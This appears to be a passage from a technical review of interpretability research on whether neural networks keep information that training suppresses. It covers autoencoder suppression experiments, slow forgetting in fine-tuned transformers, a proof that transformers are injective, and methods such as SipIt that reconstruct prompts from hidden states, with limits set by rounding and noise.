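The study found nearly equal weights, which do not completely remove the order of the moves. The head writes a vector $a_R$ for each move right and $a_U$ for each move up. If it gives the first move a weight of 0.34 and the second 0.33, its outputs for the walks right-up-up and up-right-up differ by $0.01\,(a_R - a_U)$. Only exactly equal weights would remove this difference. The earlier positions also still hold the individual moves.

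The same models also retain information they don't need to predict the next step. In one version of the task, obstacles give three positions the same next-step probabilities, but the stream after attention still distinguishes them. After the MLP, linear probes recover the coordinates much less well. The study also trained recurrent networks, which predicted the walks equally well but mixed the coordinates with other content. A recurrent network has to distinguish the three positions because they lead to different futures and it cannot access earlier moves. In a transformer, the distinction is a by-product of averaging.

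In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), a small transformer kept nearly all the information about the bracket sequences it read. In its training data, these sequences were scattered among other tokens. After seven brackets there are 35 possible sequences, but only four possible values for the number still open. Linear probes on the hidden states could tell the full sequences apart with almost no loss. The paper's explanation is that no compact summary of these data is enough for prediction. That may be right for the brackets, but it can't fully explain what transformers keep, because it would predict that the coin disappears.

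### Hiding a feature behind an output

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, study suppression by training, in a network small enough to trace every feature through it. It is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it:

$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b).$$

The input $x$ has 16 features, and the hidden vector $h$ has only four dimensions. Each feature is absent 90% of the time and otherwise has a size between 0.2 and 1. The encoder $E$ gives each feature a direction in the hidden space, and two features, A and B, have exactly opposite directions.

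Because A and B have opposite directions in this arrangement, no linear edit can remove B and spare A. Samanta and colleagues tried LEACE on 30 models. It reduced the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502, where 0.5 is chance, but it also more than doubled the error in reconstructing A. If the two directions were not quite opposite, a linear map could remove one and preserve the other exactly, but it would amplify some inputs by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the directions. This factor is about seven when $\rho$ is −0.99.

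A nonlinear output can suppress B alone. The researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained the rest of the network with an added penalty on B's squared output. In 100 models with opposed features, that output fell almost to zero, and its AUROC for detecting B was 0.505. When they restored a single number, B's output bias, from a copy saved before the suppression, the AUROC rose to 0.815.

When an input contains only B, with size $m$, the output unit computes $q m + b_B$ and passes the result through the ReLU. In all 100 models $q$ was still positive, so a larger $m$ still gave a larger sum, but training had made the bias $b_B$ so negative that the sum hardly ever rose above zero. Raising the bias works because it lets the larger sums through the ReLU again. Changing the bias can't change the order of the sums, so no bias would have helped if training had scrambled that order.

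The recovery is only partial, with the repaired output detecting 35.5% of the inputs that contain B at a threshold that gives about 1% false alarms. One reason is that A and B share an axis, so the hidden vector holds only the difference between their sizes. An input with A at 0.3 and no B gives the same hidden vector as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no decoder can tell them apart. This loss comes from the encoder and was there before any suppression.

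Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which turns the negative sums into large positive outputs but doesn't restore the feature. Suppose $q$ is 1 and the bias is −2. An input with B at 0.5 gives −1.5, while one with A at 0.5 gives −2.5, because A lowers the sum. The absolute value turns these into 1.5 and 2.5, so the output for B is higher when only A is present than when only B is. The AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. Someone who tested the repair only on inputs containing B would have seen the output rise and wrongly reported that the feature was back.

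How well the bias repair works also depends on the architecture. With a second, trainable layer between the fixed encoder and the output, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. With GELU, a smooth activation function, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC stayed at 0.851, so there was no loss in AUROC to repair.

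### When the encoder can change

Because the encoder was fixed, B's contribution to the hidden vector could not change, so its survival there is not evidence of what training would normally do. Samanta and colleagues therefore repeated the suppression on 30 models and let the encoder learn at the same rate as the rest of the model. The length of B's vector in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer helped, and the AUROC of a linear probe on the hidden vector fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

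By the usual standards this would count as deletion, but a probe built from many small decision trees still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding noise a tenth the typical size of the unsuppressed hidden vector lowered the tree probe's score to 0.502 after suppression, whereas the same noise without suppression had barely affected it, leaving it at 0.915. Suppression had therefore made B very small without quite removing it, and, as in the earlier Gaussian example, the noise destroyed what was left.

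The sparse inputs probably explain much of the tree probe's success. In about 21% of inputs, all 15 other features are absent, so the hidden vector is exactly zero without B and slightly nonzero with it. A tree can separate these two cases with tight boundaries around zero. A probe that recognized only these cases and guessed on all the others would score about 0.685.

The penalty on B's output is not the main cause of the shrinking. Samanta and colleagues showed this by starting from the 30 models with a silenced output and an intact encoder, and training each in three ways for 5,000 steps. The table gives the length of B's encoder vector and the AUROC of the probes.

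| Further training | Length of B's vector | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other 15 outputs, B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other 15 outputs, B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Training the other outputs shrinks B about eightyfold, although B's own output plays no part in the loss. B is independent of the other features, so its presence in the hidden vector can't help to reconstruct them and only gets in the way. Samanta and colleagues make this precise for a simplified case. Let $v$ be B's vector in the encoder, $\sigma_B^2$ the variance of B, and $n$ the number of features. If the rest of the network responds to B linearly and stays fixed, the error on the other outputs is

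$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^\top H v ,$$

where $H$ measures how strongly those outputs respond to each hidden direction. Training by small gradient steps then shrinks $v$ exponentially in every direction that affects the other outputs. An exponential decay never reaches zero, which fits the faint trace that the trees detect. Directions that affect none of the other outputs don't shrink at all.

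The formula may also help explain why the coin stays in the stream. In a wide stream, a model can store one useless coin along a direction that hardly disturbs its predictions, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove it. Many coins in a narrow stream would be harder to store without disturbing predictions. The coin experiment did not measure this interference, so this explanation is a guess.

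In the third row of the table, the linear probe gets worse even though B's vector keeps its full length. The other features' vectors have changed, and they act as noise for a linear probe.

### Fast suppression and slow forgetting

The researchers could switch B on and off in the autoencoder's training data. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies the more common situation in which the unwanted material stops appearing. Its data come from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one symbol, which expands into two, and each of these expands again, producing 16 tokens after four rounds. The main experiment uses 24 symbols, and at every level each symbol can expand in six ways, which act as synonyms.

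Luo and colleagues trained a four-block transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted half of the rules and continued training for up to ten million steps on sequences that used only the other half. The loss did not directly penalize the deleted rules.

The share of deleted rules in the model's own output soon fell from one half to almost zero. To test whether the model could still interpret them, the researchers took sequences made from kept rules, replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym, and compared the final-layer vectors before and after the replacement. In the original model, the two vectors were nearly identical, as they should be for synonyms. They began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more training than it took for the model to stop producing the deleted rules. Over the same period, the model could still use a context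 written with deleted rules to predict a continuation written with kept ones.

The time to suppression is proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the time until the representation is later lost is proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Dividing the learning rate by ten makes suppression take ten times as long and the loss of the representation a hundred times as long.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to Adam, the training algorithm, which moves each weight by roughly $\eta$ at every step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their signs are random, it moves only about $\eta\sqrt t$, so the time needed to cover a given distance is proportional to $1/\eta^2$. On this account, a consistent gradient suppresses the behaviour, while the representation decays because the weights move randomly. A further test supports this explanation: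 when the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely, the representation decayed just as before. A strong enough pull towards the original weights preserved the representation for the whole run.

In the autoencoder, the gradient itself shrank B because B kept appearing in the inputs and interfering with the other outputs. The deleted rules no longer appeared in the training data at all. Their closest match in the autoencoder is the run with B always set to zero, where B's vector received no gradient and kept its exact length. But a transformer uses the same weights for kept and deleted rules, so training on the kept ones can gradually damage the deleted ones.

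The slow change also falls short of deletion in the strict sense. Luo and colleagues also used linear probes to read the symbol behind an expansion, but trained them only on kept rules and tested them on deleted ones. These probes fail once the model stops encoding kept and deleted rules in the same way, even if a probe trained on deleted rules would succeed. The tokens in the context still determine the symbol, but the model has lost the ability to turn them into the form that its later computation uses.

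Retraining on the full grammar gives separate evidence that the weights had lost information about the deleted rules. When retraining started between the fast and the slow change, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them. After the slow change, it relearned only the top level's rules faster than a new model. This test used a single training run.

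### From small models to large ones

Larger language models also encode belief states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) fed long sequences of letters from 40 hidden Markov models to six open language models with up to nine billion parameters. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Replacing the encoded belief with an unrelated one made the models' predictions much worse, so the models use the encoded belief.

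The models seem to leave some of the information unused. For most combinations of model and process, a separately trained readout of an intermediate layer predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did. But Balcells and colleagues did not test whether the models drop facts about the sequence that have become useless. Adding a coin to their sequences would be an easy way to test this and to see whether the toy result holds at this scale.

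Much less of the autoencoder study transfers to language models, because the autoencoder has no attention or residual stream. Its tree probe benefits from inputs in which nearly all features are absent, whereas a language model's stream is full of other content at every position. The bias repair relies on a ReLU at the output, but a language model ends in a softmax. Samanta and colleagues tried a similar repair on a small transformer, where raising a suppressed token's bias increased its average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. As they point out, a higher bias always raises a token's probability, so this doesn't show that the model can again distinguish contexts where the token belongs. They make no claim about large models, but their checks apply to models of any size. These are to test a repair on inputs without the feature, and to measure both the size of an output and how well it ranks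 inputs.

Luo and colleagues moved closer to real text by training a 34-million-parameter model on documents that mix English and French sentences, then continuing on English alone. The model stopped producing French well within the first 100 steps, but its vectors for coherent and scrambled French sentences became more alike only after about 100 steps. Until then the model could relearn French almost immediately, but after 1,000 steps it needed nearly as much training as a model that had never seen French. The delay is much shorter than in the artificial grammar, since 100 steps cover only about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the original training.

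They also fine-tuned two coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python files that used a single style of indentation or string formatting. They found a similar delay only in some cases. A large model that has stopped producing something may therefore still represent it, but how long it does so has to be measured for each model and kind of training.

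## Whether the forward pass loses any of the input

Probing for one feature at a time can show that information survives, but rarely that it is gone. A more general question is whether a model ever maps two different prompts to the same vector. If it never does, the vector identifies the prompt, and with enough computation one could recover from it every fact the prompt determines.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformers that read from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Llama, almost never do. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final-layer vector at the last token of prompt $s$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. If the initial parameters come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, then with probability one

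$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts within the model's maximum length. Here $\theta_T$ stands for the parameters after any finite number $T$ of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Mathematicians call such a function injective. The result extends to vectors in the middle of a text, because later tokens don't affect them. Each one is the last-token vector of the text so far.

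### Why exact collisions are so unlikely

Some parts of a transformer merge inputs, such as LayerNorm, which gives almost the same output for $x$ and $2x$. But these parts merge points in a continuous space, and the possible prompts occupy only finitely many of those points, so two different prompts need not be merged. Images, by contrast, vary continuously, so a narrow layer has to lose some of the variation. In the image networks that Spiridonov and colleagues studied, a linear decoder recovered less of a layer's input when the layer squeezed more directions of variation into each output.

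The proof holds two prompts fixed and varies the parameters. Consider the squared distance between the two vectors,

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2 .$$

A transformer combines sums, products, exponentials and a few other smooth operations, so $h$ is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. For example, suppose a model with a single parameter $\theta$ maps two prompts to $\theta$ and $\theta^2$. These are equal only when $\theta$ is 0 or 1, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being either value.

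We therefore need only one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different last vectors. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, we can make the attention and MLPs output zero, so that the last vector is an embedding plus a position code, and choose embeddings and position codes that make this sum differ between the prompts. If they differ only earlier, we can make a head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy the token from there. So $h$ is not zero everywhere, and the parameters that make the two prompts collide have volume zero. There are finitely many prompts, so the parameters that make at least one pair collide also have volume zero.

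Nikolaou and colleagues show that training has zero probability of moving a model into the collision set. A gradient step maps $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. To reach the collision set with positive probability, the step would have to flatten a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero. But the determinant of the step's derivative is real-analytic and not identically zero, so it is zero only on a set of volume zero. Outside that set, the step can stretch and bend a region but not flatten it. The argument applies to each step in turn, whatever the training batches.

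In the earlier example, a head with the matrix $-P$ removes everything in a subspace. For this to give two prompts the same representation, the weights would have to satisfy exact equalities, which happens with probability zero in training. The theorem still allows training to reach $-0.999999P$, which leaves a millionth of the content in the subspace.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof requires analytic activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU. It does not cover the OPT models with the token detectors, because they use ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Many of today's largest models send each token to a few of many MLPs, and this hard selection is not analytic either. The proof also does not cover BERT, because every position in BERT attends to the whole text, so Pimentel and colleagues' argument about BERT still depends on an assumption.

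Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theorem to the last-token vector at every layer. At each layer, either some pair of prompts produces the same vector for all parameter settings, or such collisions occur only on a set of parameter settings with volume zero. The extension also covers training with Adam under mild assumptions, but not gradient clipping or low-precision training, which are both common.

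The most serious gap is that the theorem assumes exact real numbers. A computer stores parameters in a format with finitely many values, and any finite set has volume zero. The theorem allows exceptions of volume zero, so it guarantees nothing about any model on an actual computer. It makes collisions seem implausible, but the remaining evidence has to come from experiments.

### Searching for collisions

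Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and the Pile, and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion in each model. They counted any distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts in four of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
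| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The vectors also grow longer with depth. When von Strauss divided the distances between the prompts that were hardest to separate by the average vector length, the result stayed roughly constant across layers, so the growth in distance does not mean that later layers separate prompts better.

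The distances in the first layer are tiny because, before any attention, a Llama model has identical vectors at the final position for all prompts that end in the same token. The first attention block begins to separate these vectors, but only slightly.

In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting vectors. For Gemma-3-1B, they compared more than 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions.

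Neither test focuses on the hardest cases. Two random prompts differ in most of their tokens, and the second test changes the last token, whose embedding goes directly into the vector being compared. A collision is more likely between long prompts that differ only in one token far from the end, because that difference can reach the last position only through attention.

### Reading a prompt back from its vectors

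Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the theorem into an algorithm, SipIt, which reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. It relies on each vector depending only on the token at its position and the tokens before it.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the unknown prompt is *ab*. SipIt runs the model on *a*, *b* and *c* and compares each result with the observed vector at the first position. Only *a* matches, so it then runs the model on *aa*, *ab* and *ac* and compares each vector at the second position with the observed one. Only *ab* matches. This takes at most six trials, whereas testing all two-token prompts would take up to nine.

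SipIt's advantage over searching through whole prompts grows quickly with prompt length. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, it needs at most about a million trials, while there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. It also uses gradients to guess which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of them random strings, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with over an hour when the tokens were tried in random order.

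SipIt is far better at extracting information than any probe in the earlier sections because it can run the model to compute the exact vector for any guessed token, while a probe has to learn from examples how the model encodes a feature. SipIt recovers each token from the vector at that token's own position, so its success shows that the vectors at all positions together determine the prompt, but not that the last vector alone does. The theorem implies that the last vector is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from it to future work.

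Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower way to invert the last layer of GPT-2 Small, again using the vectors at all positions. At each position, their method starts from an arbitrary embedding and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's output matches the observed vector. It then tests the real tokens closest to the adjusted embedding. With limits of 1,000 steps and 2,000 tokens per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token web prompts exactly. Raising the limits to 2,000 steps and 10,000 tokens increased the rate to 97.5%. A fast version with 600 steps and 100 tokens recovered 35%, and only 10% on Wikipedia. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all 100, and the slower method recovered 96 at its best setting.

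Every setting used the same vectors, so SipIt's perfect score on the shared prompts shows that those vectors contained the missing tokens. SipIt can also detect its own mistakes without access to the prompt, because a wrong token produces a vector that doesn't match. The accumulated error is then about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct prompt.

Most errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the embeddings of common words lying so close together that a small search error can select a neighbour. That is plausible, but common words would account for the most errors anyway because they occur so often.

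### How much a single vector holds

A decoder recovers much less when it receives only the last vector and has to learn the encoding from examples. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to translate this vector into input embeddings for a second language model, which tries to reconstruct the original text. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, it recovered about half of the words. With Llama-3.1-8B, recovery was best at layers 10 to 15 of 32. Recovery fell sharply after training on mismatched pairs of vectors and texts, so the second model was not just guessing plausible sentences.

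Recovery falls as the text gets longer. For Llama-3.2-3B, a score for individual word overlap dropped from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at both 128 and 256, while the general topic survived much better. Even in short passages, the decoder often gets details wrong. One text was about submissions to the 37th Academy Awards and mentioned 18 films, but from its vector the decoder wrote about the 80th Academy Awards and 14 films.

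Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, reports a much more severe failure with 512-token inputs. A trained decoder recovered 5.0% of the tokens from the last vector of a small transformer trained to predict the next token, barely more than the 4.7% it recovered from an untrained transformer. A new decoder recovered 33.5% when the same architecture had been trained to reproduce its input instead. The method can therefore recover information stored in a form that is easy to decode, and Badger concludes that ordinary language models retain little of their input.

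That conclusion conflicts with the theorem if it is about mutual information, but not if it is about usable information. Badger counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a fixed amount of computation, about a day on one H100 processor, and by that standard the vectors hold little usable information. An injective model need not store its input in a form that is easy to recover, because predicting the next token seldom requires more than a small part of the input.

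A single vector can't retain all the information in a long enough text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, so it can hold at most 65,536 bits. Specifying an arbitrary token from the vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, and some prompts must produce exactly the same vector. Ordinary English needs closer to three bits per token, which raises the limit to about 22,000 tokens, still well below the 128,000 the model accepts. This limit doesn't apply to the vectors at all positions taken together, because each new 17-bit token adds a vector that can hold another 65,536 bits.

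### Vectors that almost coincide

Collisions can also appear in much shorter prompts if two vectors are so close that rounding makes them equal. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence of $n$ tokens with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. It proves that if information about position fades with distance, the final vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as $n$ grows.

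Attention can lose a count in low precision because it computes averages. Suppose a head attends equally to an opening token, which contributes 0, and to 50 copies of the digit 1, each of which contributes 1. The average is $50/51 \approx 0.9804$. With 51 copies it is $51/52 \approx 0.9808$. These differ in exact arithmetic, as we would expect from the injectivity theorem, but in bfloat16 both round to 0.98047, so the head's output is the same for 50 digits as for 51.

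Barbero and colleagues measured this in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a string. At about 50 digits, adding one more digit changed the final vector by an amount close to the limit of the number format's precision. Varying the digits delayed the effect, and in a copying task a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. These results are compatible with those of the collision tests because the prompts in those tests were ordinary text and code.

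They also asked Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero. From about 300 digits it began to answer "one". The model may still have had the zero, since the zero has its own position, where the vector starts as the embedding of that digit. Later positions may have given it too little attention. A hint to check carefully improved the answers, but it also said that the digit was not necessarily a 1, which makes "zero" a better guess.

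*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that *Transformers need glasses!* treats only a repeated last token. In models where every token reads the whole text, changing one token among $n$ shifts the vectors at other positions by an amount proportional to $1/n$. Left-to-right models are harder to analyse because early tokens have more influence, but *Continuity and Isolation* proves a related continuity result for them. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) relates the effect that Barbero and colleagues found to rank collapse, in which the vectors at different positions become nearly identical as depth increases. Rank collapse implies that effect, but it only really occurs in linear systems.

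Near-collisions can also occur in ordinary sentences. *TIDE* (2026) compared sentences that differ in a single token in a one-billion-parameter Llama-type model. The average distance between their vectors stayed small until the last few layers, and for numbers it was still small in the last layer. If an MLP magnifies differences by at most a factor of $L$, two vectors at distance $\delta$ produce outputs at most $L\delta$ apart. When $\delta$ is small, the model may therefore have to treat the two sentences almost alike, even though their vectors differ.

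### Rounding and noise

Von Strauss proves that the map from prompts to vectors stays injective as long as every vector moves by less than $m/2$, where $m$ is the smallest distance between any two vectors. Rounding to a grid with step $\delta$ moves each entry by at most $\delta/2$, so it moves a vector with $d$ entries by at most $\sqrt d\,\delta/2$. Vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so rounding cannot make two prompts collide if $m$ is larger than $64\delta$.

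Von Strauss ran Llama-3 and Qwen models in bfloat16 on a pool of 100,000 texts and found no two prompts with identical vectors at any layer. Rounding the stored vectors to 8 bits produced no collisions either. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

The 4-bit grid was crude because the largest entry in a layer set the step size for all the others. If the largest entry is 15, the step is 2, and every entry between −1 and 1 becomes zero. Von Strauss notes that a better scale could reduce the damage.

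Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, and SipIt still recovered every ten-token prompt from two of them. This is compatible with the previous result, because only rounding the vectors merges them directly, and the study rounded the weights and left the vectors in a finer format. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different model, which can separate prompts just as well. In the three models they compared with unrounded versions, the smallest distance in the last layer even grew, by factors between 1.5 and 5.

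Random noise has a similar effect. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) studied whether noise can stop someone from reading a prompt out of stored vectors. A trained decoder recovered 94% of the texts exactly when it received a full sequence of clean GPT-2 vectors. It recovered none when noise was added to the vectors, with more noise on the entries that matter less for the model's predictions.

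Bell also tried 1,536 kinds of Gaussian noise on single vectors from the middle layers of several models. None of them both kept the model's predictions reasonably intact and hid a vector's prompt from an attacker who knew the type of noise and had a large set of candidates to choose from. The differences between these prompts' vectors therefore cannot be microscopic, because a little harmless noise would have hidden them. However, the candidates were separate passages of 32 or 64 tokens, and the vectors of two passages that differ in only one feature could be much closer together.

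### Distinct vectors and unreadable tokens

If a vector identifies the prompt, it holds exactly as much information about any feature as the prompt does, including features the prompt only hints at, such as the hidden coin in the toy models. So in exact arithmetic, the forward pass of a left-to-right transformer almost never deletes information in the strict sense. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. With the finite-precision number formats used in practice, this is a good default assumption for short, ordinary texts but a poor one for long or repetitive texts.

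The theorem does not distinguish between ways of storing the input. A model that gave every prompt a unique random serial number would be injective, but a probe trained on some prompts and their numbers would learn nothing about the others. A model that stored each token along a fixed direction would also be injective, and a linear probe could read the tokens perfectly. An untrained transformer is injective too.

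This is why injectivity is compatible with the collapse that Feucht and colleagues found at the last tokens of words. By the theorem, the vector at the end of a word determines all the word's pieces at every layer after the first attention block, but the linearly usable information falls. Kaplan and colleagues got the model to spell out most such words, which is more informative here than the theorem because it shows that the model's own layers can decode the pieces.

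SipIt helps most in testing whether a token's identity disappears from its own position near the output, which the layer-by-layer probes left open. Słowikowski and Majewski ran SipIt on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, and it identified every token from the vector at that token's position, given the text before it. The last layer therefore still holds the token's identity, at least in that model and for short prompts. SipIt doesn't show whether a position also holds earlier tokens, such as "Star" at the position of "Wars", because it doesn't have to recover them from that position's vector.

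Injectivity also doesn't show which information a model uses. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from vectors to the model's output probabilities, with the same caveats about precision. Different prompts almost surely lead to different next-token probabilities, so any change to the text affects the output, even if only slightly. On a strict reading, the model therefore ignores none of its input and deletes none of it.

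The size of a difference between two vectors is more informative than whether one exists. To study whether a model keeps the subject's grammatical number, a researcher could take pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and measure the distance between their vectors at each layer. Comparing this distance with the rounding step would show whether the numerical format can still represent the difference. Comparing it with the distances between sentences whose subjects have the same grammatical number would show how much variation from other content a reader has to separate it from.
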